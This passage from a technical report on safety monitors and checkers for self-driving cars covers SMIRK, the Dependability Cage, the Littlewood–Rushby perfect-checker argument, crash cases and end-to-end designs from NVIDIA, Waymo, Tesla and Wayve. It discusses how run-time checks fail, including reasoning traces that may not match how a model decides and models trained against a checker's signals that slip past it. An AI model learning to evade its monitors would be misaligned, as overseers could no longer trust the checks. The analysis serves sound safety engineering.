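A proof of the formula doesn't guarantee that the numbers put into it are right. If the checker assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared on an icy road, it will approve a gap that is far too short. *VLM-CASE* (2026) limits the assumed braking to what the road surface allows and adds a margin that grows as visibility falls. A vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, assesses these conditions, so its mistakes can make the calculated safe distance too short. However, a checker that strictly enforces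 cautious distances will sometimes brake when a collision is still easy to avoid. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative.

### SMIRK, whose monitor can only cancel braking

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system with a monitor, and published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

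SMIRK's radar first looks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks whether the detection is plausible. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

The monitor can therefore cancel braking but not start it. It is meant to prevent *ghost braking*, emergency braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. This design suits a car with a driver, who can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can't counteract a sudden needless stop.

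A separate team tested the network on pedestrian figures that were not in its training data. These are the results for 158,066 images within 80 metres.

| | Network alone | Network with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

SMIRK needed the autoencoder to meet its requirement of no more than one false detection per 1,000 images, and it passed easily with it. The autoencoder also increased the number of missed pedestrians fourteenfold, but SMIRK still met its requirements because Borg and colleagues had allowed for many misses. About half of the 330 false detections were poorly fitting boxes around real children, so the autoencoder's benefit was smaller than it appears in the table.

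This increase would have been hard to predict from the developers' earlier tests, where the autoencoder raised misses only from 173 to 193. In the later results, it caused 2,762 extra misses over all distances, and 2,546 of them were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The development data contained only three pedestrian figures, none of them a worker, so the autoencoder probably rejected him because he differed from them. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK also keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images show.

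Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all of them, including four with the construction worker, so misses in single images don't necessarily lead to collisions. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. In 13 further tests with shapes such as cones and cubes, SMIRK never braked.

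The autoencoder could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person at close range, so the developers switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres. SMIRK's monitor would be unsuitable for the city car because it cancels braking for unfamiliar objects, whereas a driverless car should slow down when one is in its path.

### The Connected Dependability Cage, whose monitors can stop the car

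In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) gave their monitors the opposite power. They fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidar and tested it in a parking lot.

The *Function Monitor* compares the objects that a camera network and a lidar network detect within a "safe zone" around the car, which grows with speed and turns with the steering. In the test, the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor signalled the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

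The design calls for a majority vote among several networks, but the test car had only two. When two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one to trust, so stopping was a sensible response. If both networks had missed the box, the monitor would have found no disagreement.

The *Anomaly Monitor* checks for inputs unlike the network's training data. When a person lay down in the car's path, a posture missing from that data, the monitor stopped the car and recorded the scene. The researchers then retrained the network on the recording. The network now recognised the person, so the monitor no longer stopped the car. This is an improvement only if the car's ordinary planner brakes for the person instead, so tests of the retrained network should also check the planner.

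Aslam and colleagues planned for the car to switch to simpler perception software after an anomaly. This software groups lidar points and matches them to shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Someone lying on the road may not fit the pedestrian shape, and the team has not yet tested the switch. The published tests show that the monitors can work but give no error rates.

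### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Two channels that each fail occasionally tend to fail on the same hard cases, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby found an exception for a checker that is simple enough to be *possibly perfect*, meaning that it might never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs.

Suppose the doer fails once in 1,000 demands, and engineers put the chance that the checker is imperfect at 1 in 100. The system can fail only if the doer fails and the checker is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect checker fails every time the doer does. The probability of a system failure is then at most:

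1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the second is the chance that the checker's design contains a mistake, not the chance that the checker fails in a particular encounter. A dark, rainy night makes the doer more likely to fail but cannot change whether the checker's design contains a mistake, so the usual problem of cases that are hard for both does not arise.

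If every car in a fleet has the same checker, the result is an average that the fleet would not actually experience. Suppose the fleet has a million encounters a year. There is a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and the fleet has no failures. In the other 1% of cases, the fleet could have as many as 1,000 failures a year. The average is 10.

Littlewood developed the idea after working on the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main shutdown system contains about 100,000 lines of code, which nobody could plausibly call perfect. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software. Engineers can support a claim that a channel is perfect with mathematical proof and extensive testing, but a single relevant failure in testing disproves it, and they must then replace the channel.

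The engineers' judgements of the doer and the checker can still be linked. If they see the doer fail in a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust the checker less too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding an allowance for causes common to both channels. They suggest 1 in 100,000, which doubles the system's estimate to about 2 in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the problem in a later paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

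That allowance is a serious obstacle for the city car. Its detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, so a checker with a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect would just meet the budget of one miss in a million. But the allowance for common causes alone would be ten times that budget.

### Why the argument fails with a learned detector

If the checker measures the gap from the learned detector's list of objects, it will approve a path through anyone the detector has missed, even if engineers have proved that its code applies the RSS formula correctly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise notes, in discussing RSS, that nobody can guarantee the car will keep its distance if perception doesn't detect the vehicle ahead.

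The claim of perfection has to cover everything the checker depends on, including its sensors. Engineers already know that the detector misses some people, so the chance that this checker is imperfect is 100%. If the doer fails once in 1,000 demands, the calculation becomes 1/1,000 × 1, so the checker does not improve the result. A second learned detector would help in practice, but it would not improve the calculation because it would be imperfect too.

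The city car's radar channel contains no learned part, but it isn't perfect either, because it misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a measured property matches the real danger better in some cases than in others, so the match is a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

Their argument applies better to parts that don't have to perceive the road. Candidates include the gateway that limits steering commands and the switch that chooses between the main channel and the fallback. For the radar channel, developers still need the trials that the redundancy guideline requires.

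### A budget for delay

At 50 km/h, every tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. If the city car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which a dry road allows, it stops 12 metres after the brakes take hold. If a person is 25 metres ahead, that leaves 13 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes take hold. This is one way to divide up the half second the car is designed to take, again with invented figures.

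| Step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Radar scan and processing | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| A second check confirms the first | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| The braking request reaches the brakes | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| The brakes take hold | 0.15 s | 2.1 m |
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 1.7 s | 12.1 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 19.0 m |

The car stops with 6 metres to spare. When it brakes at its usual 7 metres per second squared, it has about 4 metres to spare, enough for at most three more confirming checks. On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs just over 26 metres in total to stop, so it hits the person at about 13 km/h even if every step works. The checker therefore needs a lower speed limit for wet roads.

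In such a budget, a designer has to allow for the slowest case in every step, not just the average. SMIRK's network usually took 22 milliseconds to process an image, but the longest time in the tests was 52. At 50 km/h, a car travels only 40 centimetres further in the extra time.

### A budget for false alarms

A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car makes a needless intervention about every 28 hours. The fleet of 2,000 cars drives 10 million hours a year, so it would make 360,000 needless interventions a year.

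Some needless emergency stops would injure people, for example when the car behind fails to stop. If one in 10,000 did so (also an invented figure), these stops would cause 36 injuries a year, while the checker would prevent about 99 dangerous misses. The checker would still be worth having, but the injuries would offset more than a third of its benefit.

False alarms tend to last, because a drain cover that reflects radar usually still reflects it a tenth of a second later. Requiring two successive checks to agree therefore removes fewer of them than it would if the checks were independent. If one false alarm in ten persists to the next check, the interval between false alarms rises from 28 hours to about 280. With independent checks, it would rise to about 28 million hours.

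Engineers can also make false alarms less harmful. The checker could respond to an uncertain detection 60 metres ahead by slowing the car gently, and save emergency braking for when there is no time to slow gently. This works only if the radar can detect people that far away.

### From the first alarm to a safe stop

Suppose the checker starts rejecting plans from the city car's main computer. The handover to the fallback has four stages, and engineers have to design each one to work even when something else has already gone wrong.

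The checker can send a fresh approval every tenth of a second, with the switch treating a missing approval as a rejection. This is safer than sending a signal only when the checker finds a problem, because a failed checker would then look the same as one that had found no problem.

**Arbitration.** If the gap ahead is already shorter than the safe distance, the switch triggers immediate braking. Otherwise it hands control to the fallback, so the fallback must already be running and have a current path ready.

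*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reactive and proactive planners. A *reactive* planner changes its behaviour after it has identified a problem, while a *proactive* planner follows a path that keeps several responses possible until the situation is clear. For example, a proactive planner approaches a crossing hidden behind a van slowly enough to stop if someone appears. Zheng and colleagues found that engineers mostly handle internal faults reactively, and that formal guarantees typically cover physical hazards, while methods for unfamiliar objects still rely heavily on testing. The city car could combine the two approaches by accepting a plan from the main computer only if the fallback could stop the car safely from every point along it.

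**Degraded driving.** If the car slows from 50 to 15 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it takes 5 seconds and travels 44 metres. If the nearest safe place is another 200 metres away, the car needs 48 more seconds to reach it at that speed. The fallback therefore has to work for about a minute. During that time, the switch should not return control to the main computer, even if its plans look normal again, because an intermittent fault could make the car alternate between two paths.

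To reach a **minimal risk condition**, the car stops, holds its brakes, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help. It should not move again until somebody knows what went wrong.

The switch itself can fail in several ways, and the city car needs a separate answer to each.

| Failure of the switch | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| It stays on the main computer | Rejected plans still control the car | The radar channel can brake through its own link |
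| It stays on the fallback | The car slows down and stops without need | None needed if this is rare |
| It sends nothing | The steering and brakes receive no commands | They follow a stored stopping path after 0.1 seconds of silence |
| It alternates between the two | The car swerves or brakes unevenly | A lock keeps the fallback in control until the car has stopped |

The first safeguard is incomplete, because the radar channel can brake but not steer. Engineers can test for a stuck switch before each trip by sending it a dangerous plan while the car is parked. If the switch accepts the plan, the car stays parked.

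A switch can also work as designed and still ignore a true alarm. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor measured the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. The designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. Investigators recommended that the monitor always be able to trigger the warning.

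### Tempe, 2018

The crash of an Uber test car shows how several weaknesses in a handover can combine. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing.

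The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. To reduce false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, so that it could confirm the danger or the operator could take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. By then even full braking could not have prevented the collision, and in such cases Uber's design called only for a warning sound and gradual slowing. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

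Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as an independent checker, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The designers had avoided arbitrating between the two systems by turning one off. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

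The operator was the only fallback left, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Her inattention doesn't excuse the design, since a person who rarely has to intervene is likely to stop paying attention.

A simple checker that braked for any solid object in the car's lane might not have saved the woman. She began to enter the lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact. With the city car's half-second delay and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the Uber car would still have hit her at roughly 25 mph (40 km/h). To stop in time, a checker also has to predict that someone in the next lane will keep walking. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving.

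### San Francisco, 2023

In the second crash, a manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk injured someone further. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h).

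Cruise explained the cause in a recall report to NHTSA that November. Its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which the taxi was designed to move out of traffic. The switch and the fallback both worked as designed, but they acted on the wrong classification.

Pulling over is often the right choice. A taxi that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. But moving with someone underneath the car is a worse mistake than staying still unnecessarily, because it may kill them within seconds, whereas people can usually deal with a blocked road. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision.

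The city car's fallback could make the same error, because it drives to a safe place at 15 km/h whenever the main channel fails. None of its sensors covers the ground beneath the car, and the radar channel detects only obstacles ahead. Its designers should therefore add a condition to the handover that keeps the car still after any contact that might have involved a person, until somebody on the scene confirms that nobody is under it or beside its wheels.

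## When one learned model does the whole driving task

The city car's detector passes a list of pedestrians to a hand-written planner. Many developers now train one end-to-end model to do both jobs. In the version NVIDIA describes in its safety report, the model outputs a path for the car, so the first sign of a missed pedestrian may be a path that runs through the person.

### What the module boundaries were for

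Engineers use the boundary between detector and planner in several ways. Before release, testers compare the detector's list with the people who were actually there. On the road, a monitor can check the list against radar data. After a crash, investigators can see whether the detector missed the person or the planner failed to respond to the detection. Safety engineers can also give the detector its own requirement, such as no more than one miss in 10,000 encounters.

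The parts of an end-to-end model pass each other *embeddings*, long rows of numbers whose meaning emerges from training. Developers compare the model's final path with a good one, and the training procedure adjusts every layer to reduce the difference, so the early layers learn to pass on whatever helps the later ones. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a pedestrian, for whom some of the numbers might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. No programmer chose those features, and none can look up the number that means "person ahead". Retraining may also change what the numbers mean.

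Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, sees the old boundaries between perception, prediction and planning as a weakness, and calls the interface between them ill-defined in a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. He has a point, since a perception output such as "pedestrian, standing still" leaves out whether the person is about to step off the kerb.

The term "end-to-end" can also refer only to how a system is trained. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that developers can keep separate modules and still train them together. A system trained this way may still have boundaries between modules that engineers can check.

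### Which guidelines still apply

The gateway, the second power supply and the radar channel work as before, so both of the city car's guidelines mostly still apply. However, engineers lose the safeguards that used the detector's output, such as confidence thresholds and rules that reject pedestrians detected floating above the ground.

They also have to rewrite the detector's requirement for the whole model, for example: "Plan a path that stops short of a person ahead in all but one of 10,000 encounters." The model could then fail because it didn't detect the person or because it planned a bad path, and the test result alone would not show which.

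An end-to-end model also gives designers more reason to share sensors between the model and its checker. The city car's designers could easily keep the radar out of a camera detector, but an end-to-end model usually drives better with every sensor available. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), for instance, describes one learned encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar. If the city car's model also used the radar, one radar fault could mislead the model and disable its checker. The designers would need a second radar, or evidence that the model drives safely without radar.

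### Where to attach the checker

Every end-to-end driving model has to produce a path or driving commands, so the path is the obvious thing to check. The checker needs its own picture of the road and a rule for what is too close, such as a safe-distance formula. It also has to test the whole strip of road the car would cover. If the model gives the car's planned position every half second, those positions are 6.9 metres apart at 50 km/h, and a checker that tested only the positions could approve a path through someone standing between two of them.

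A path check works whether the model failed to detect a person or detected them and chose badly. But it can't catch a collision with anyone the check itself fails to detect. It may also act late, because a four-second path at 50 km/h ends 56 metres ahead, so a mistake about someone further away doesn't yet appear in it.

Some models also output a list of the objects they detect. A checker can compare this list with radar or lidar data and notice that a pedestrian is missing from it while the pedestrian is still far off. But the planning part of the model may work mainly from the embeddings instead of the list. The model could then list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them, and checking the list would not reveal the error.

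A newer option is to check the model's stated reasons. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 2 Super, one of its open driving models, as producing a path and a *reasoning trace*, a text that explains the decision. If the trace includes "yield to the pedestrian" but the path doesn't slow the car, something is wrong. NVIDIA's engineers use the traces in safety validation and to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action.

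This check is weakest in the case that matters most for the city car, when the model misses the pedestrian. The model will probably output text saying that the road is clear and a path that continues ahead, so the reason and the path will agree. The stated reason may also be plausible but have little to do with how the model produced the path. Motional, a driverless-car company, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed the Concept-Wrapper Network, another way to make a network's workings easier to interpret. Better explanations should help engineers find faults, but they do not prevent the car from acting on a wrong decision.

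| What the checker tests | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The path | A path through a person the checker has detected, whatever the model's mistake | A person missing from the checker's own picture, or a mistake beyond the end of the path |
| Detected objects | A person missing from the model's list, while still far away | A path that ignores a person on the list |
| Stated reasons | A path that contradicts its explanation | A missed person, because the explanation and the path agree |

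A designer who can afford only one of these checks should choose the path, since only the car's movement can injure anyone.

### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA offers carmakers a design that keeps a conventional driving system beside the learned one, described in a product brief for Halos, the company's collection of safety hardware, software and tools (NVIDIA, 2025). Sensor data goes to both an end-to-end model and a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. Guardrails check for anomalies and uncertainty, and the car then follows either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The design resembles Mobileye's primary-guardian-fallback arrangement.

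The Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. NVIDIA classes the car's system as Level 2++, an industry term for advanced driver assistance, so a human driver is still responsible.

At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler, conventional stack when the system isn't very confident (TechInformed, 2026). That helps when confidence is low, but not if the model misses a pedestrian while its confidence is high. To catch that error, the evaluator would need to compare the model's path with what the conventional stack had detected. The guardrails may do this, but the brief doesn't explain how they work.

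If a police officer is waving traffic round a crash and the learned model has low confidence in what to do, a rules-based fallback may be even less able to interpret the scene. Switching to it is safe only if it responds by slowing down or stopping, or if a driver can take over.

NVIDIA relies on a hypervisor in its Halos operating system for segregation. The hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions so that failures elsewhere can't reach the vehicle's controls. Halos also includes rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking. It passes data between programs without copying it, which saves time but usually means the programs read the same region of memory. Engineers then have to make sure the learned model can't alter data that the conventional stack is using.

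In the brief's diagram, the two stacks also share the same sensor data. A dirty camera could therefore affect both, although they might interpret a clear image differently. NVIDIA's accounts don't specify whether the stacks run on separate chips, or how often the evaluator wrongly accepts or rejects a plan. NVIDIA's current overview page, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, mentions only "independent safety checks" for Alpamayo.

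Certificates don't fill these gaps. Kani reports that NVIDIA's operating system meets ASIL D, but that rating concerns faults, not whether a model running on the system misses pedestrians. The model in a car may also differ from the open one, since NVIDIA invites developers to adapt Alpamayo 1 into smaller models for vehicles. Evidence about the large model would then need to be confirmed on the smaller one.

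### Waymo

Waymo trains its driving model end to end, but the model outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout alongside its embeddings. One part of the model quickly combines data from the sensors. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path.

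Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent, AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

The layer's use of AI weakens any claim that it is simple enough to be perfect. A limit such as maximum sideways acceleration can be exact, but the layer's judgment of whether a path would hit someone depends on where it locates people. According to the 2025 account, the decoder that generates the paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on these signals, it may miss the same people the model misses. Waymo doesn't disclose whether the layer has its own perception or how often it rejects a path.

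The same concern applies to development, because Waymo's driver, its simulator and the Critic that looks for bad driving all derive from one foundation model. Waymo says that without a strong Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework", but a Critic adapted from the same model may still share some of the driver's weaknesses.

Training a model against a run-time check can make that check less effective. In an invented example, a model makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million encounters and a checker catches 90 of them, so 10 reach the road. If developers then train the model with the checker's signals, it may learn to avoid 80 of the 90 mistakes that the checker detects. The checker now catches only 10 of the remaining 20 mistakes, and the same 10 as before reach the road. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some run-time checks out of training.

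### Tesla

Tesla replaced its modular software with an end-to-end system. According to Understanding AI, Elluswamy said Tesla did this because human values were very difficult to write into code, even though the modular version was much easier to debug. One of his examples, reported in Teslarati, is judging whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay where they are.

Tesla has built tools to help engineers interpret and test the network, including a learned simulator and a method that reconstructs the car's surroundings in three dimensions within milliseconds. Engineers can use these tools to see that the model has misplaced an object, but the tools are safeguards only if something in the car acts on their output.

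Tesla has disclosed little about any separate program that can veto the model's path. Using several cameras gives some redundancy in sensing, but they all share the weaknesses of cameras. Independent safeguards matter more now that some cars have no driver. According to the page for Elluswamy's talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), he stated in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis were operating in Austin without a safety driver. Tesla may have more protection than it has described, but outsiders can't credit it for safeguards it hasn't disclosed.

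### Wayve

Wayve, a London company, licenses an end-to-end model to carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepts that more data alone won't remove a model's errors. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he argues for an architecture that is safe by design and still learned from data. But he warns that combining a rules-based stack with a learned one can give "the worst of both worlds", or just add cost and complexity.

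Wayve puts at least part of its protection inside the learned system. The Reuters journalist Shirouzu reports that Wayve's driving engine produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in one of the company's diagrams but found no explanation of it. If the map and the path come from the same learned features, failing to detect a pedestrian could make both wrong.

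Carmakers can add their own protection. Qualcomm (2026) offers Wayve's model to customers who use its Snapdragon Ride computers and its Active Safety software, which is already in production cars. If that software can brake regardless of what the model plans, it provides a check that Wayve's model lacks. Mercedes-Benz may soon have to decide whether to add such a check. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company, which also works with NVIDIA, has signed a production agreement to put Wayve's system in cars within two years.

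Wayve began supervised rides with Uber in London in the late summer, with a trained driver in each car as the outside check on the model (Wayve, 2026). In *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026), Wayve's Kaity Fischer said these rides would help build a safety case before the drivers leave. But a clean record would reflect the model and the driver together. To judge the model alone, Wayve also has to count the times a driver stepped in and work out what would have happened otherwise.

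| Design | What is redundant | What is segregated | What is shared | What is not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz | A learned and a conventional driving stack | Safety-critical functions, by a hypervisor | Sensor data | The evaluator's error rates |
| Waymo | Three kinds of sensor, and a check on every path | The validation layer | Possibly the model's validation signals | Whether the layer has its own perception |
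| Tesla | Several cameras | Little disclosed | One model interprets the scene and plans the path | Whether anything separate can veto a path |
| Wayve | A safety subsystem, plus whatever the carmaker adds | Qualcomm's safety software, where fitted | Possibly the features behind the safety map and the path | How the safety subsystem works |

### How many collisions a checker prevents

None of these companies says in its account how many collisions its checker prevented. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. That is strong evidence about the whole car, but Waymo gives no comparison with the validation layer switched off.

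To isolate a checker's effect, researchers have to run the same planner through the same scenes with and without the checker. Hanselaar and colleagues made such a comparison in simulation, as did Tsai and Hariri, and both teams found large benefits. But the researchers selected the failures, so neither study measured the collision rate of an end-to-end model making its own mistakes on city streets.

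An average reduction could also hide a group the checker fails to protect. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but whose crashes mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. If the city car's model and checker both did badly with reflective strips, the overall figure might barely change.

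A fair measurement must also count wrong vetoes. Topan and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one needless emergency stop at high speed per 10,000 hours. To meet it, a checker that runs ten times a second could raise only one false alarm in 360 million checks. At that rate, the city car's fleet would make 1,000 needless stops a year, compared with 360,000 if one check in a million raised a false alarm.

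Topan and colleagues can measure needless braking by replaying recorded drives, because any trigger on a clear road counts. Measuring avoided collisions requires simulated traffic that reacts to the car, since braking for one person may endanger another road user.

### Would a conventional checker veto good driving?

Wayve's main objection to rules is that nobody can write them for very unusual situations. Vijay Badrinarayanan, its vice president of AI, told Shirouzu that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in these situations, while human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious.

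A crude rule might forbid the kind of driving that Dickmann (2025) describes in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*. On a test ride, a supervised Wayve car met a delivery van at a tight left turn in an old German town. Parked cars had narrowed the street to little more than one lane. The Wayve car slowed early, kept to the right and took the turn without forcing the van to brake hard.

Suppose the car had 30 centimetres to spare on each side. A checker that required 50 would have rejected a sensible manoeuvre and left the car blocking the street. A better rule would depend on speed. At 10 km/h, with the city car's brakes and half-second delay, a car stops in less than 2 metres, so it can safely pass closer to a parked vehicle than it could at 50 km/h. Dickmann's ride is evidence of the model's skill, but it took place on one dry morning and did not include a checker. He left the question of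 how to argue that an opaque model is safe for a later interview.

Waymo takes the opposite view. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He said even the best models still make things up, and a car cannot start over after a wrong answer. Axios points out that stricter standards would favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Bosch's *Virtual Redundancy*, which covers replacing spare sensors with AI estimates, likewise makes a safety case depend on a deterministic guardrail with its own independent argument. Bosch also has a commercial interest, since it supplies carmakers.

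A redundant channel reduces the testing that the model needs. If the city car's model had to meet the limit of one miss in a million by itself, its developers would need about three million representative encounters without a miss to show this with 95% confidence. At one encounter every 10 hours, that is 30 million hours, or three years of driving for the whole fleet. Retraining the model could force them to start again. If a radar channel catches 99 in 100 of the model's misses, the model itself only has to meet a limit of one miss in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss, which the fleet could supply in about 11 days, but the developers would still have to test the radar channel on the people the model misses.

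Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a van in Japan. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced", but he also told Shirouzu that it is hard to see how it makes decisions.

A validation layer doesn't guarantee safe driving either. Ziady mentions a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. A check against traffic law should prevent both, but it isn't clear whether the layer approved those paths. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that he would not call either technology safer than the other.

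The argument for some outside check seems stronger than Wayve's objection, but the objection is a good reason to keep that check as narrow as the radar channel's. A conventional stack that judges every detail of a path will sometimes reject good driving.

The city car could use both the radar channel and a conventional stack. The radar channel could trigger emergency braking, while the conventional stack could only slow the car to 15 km/h if it rejected the model's path for any other reason. From that speed the car could stop in 3.3 metres, and an unnecessary slowdown would delay the passengers by about 17 seconds over the next 100 metres.

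## Testing the architecture and keeping its claims true

Someone other than the designers has to decide whether the finished city car matches its design. This *assessor* may work for a testing firm, a regulator or another department of the developer. Assessors rarely have time to repeat the design work, so it helps to ask for the evidence in an order that exposes gaps early and with little effort.

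### Following a requirement in both directions

The easiest check doesn't require a car. The assessor traces a safety principle through its guideline, requirement and design feature to a test result, then starts from a part, such as the radar channel's second power supply, and works back to the requirement it serves. Every item also needs a version number, because a test passed by an earlier version of the radar software doesn't cover the version in the car today.

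*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) gives the detailed results of a check of this kind. Researchers assessed the perception system of Apollo 7.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. They described the operational design domain, analysed the hazards, and set safety goals for the whole system. They then derived goals for individual components from these using *fault tree analysis*, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. For each resulting requirement, they listed design choices that would satisfy it, looked for one of them in Apollo's published material, and recorded a verdict with a reason.

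Apollo met 38 of the 58 safety requirements, including all those for conventional software, but failed most of those specific to machine learning. The design-level assessment found the 20 gaps without a test drive, though it can show only that a suitable feature exists, not that it works. The count doesn't measure how safe Apollo is, since one unmet requirement can matter more than ten others. Later versions of Apollo may also differ.

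### Breaking things on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure and watching how the rest of the car responds. The city car's segregation guideline already requires such tests on the detector's computer, and the brakes must engage within half a second.

The timing of the fault matters too. Suppose restarting the detector's computer delays the radar's braking request only if the restart begins within one 50-millisecond window of a ten-second test run. (These figures, like the others for the city car, are invented.) A restart at a random moment has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting the window, so testers would need about 600 random restarts for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. If they instead began the restart 50 milliseconds later in each run, 200 runs would be enough.

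Testing redundancy requires a different kind of injection, because a detector that misses a pedestrian isn't broken. The tester can delete the pedestrian from the detector's report, but then has to decide for how long. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) gives an example of a real miss. In simulation, Apollo detected a pedestrian while planning its path, then lost the person for a few frames and planned a new path as if the road were empty. It detected the pedestrian again too late to prevent the collision. In other runs, Apollo made errors that a tester counting only collisions would have overlooked: it stopped for an obstacle that didn't exist, or slowed for a pedestrian and then followed them instead of waiting for them to pass.

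The length of the gap is critical for the city car, which has only 0.3 seconds to spare when someone steps out 25 metres ahead. If its camera takes 20 images a second, that is six images. If a tester deletes the pedestrian from 5% of images at random, the chance that any given six in a row are affected is about 1 in 64 million. The car would almost certainly pass this test, even though a real detector could easily lose the pedestrian for a full second.

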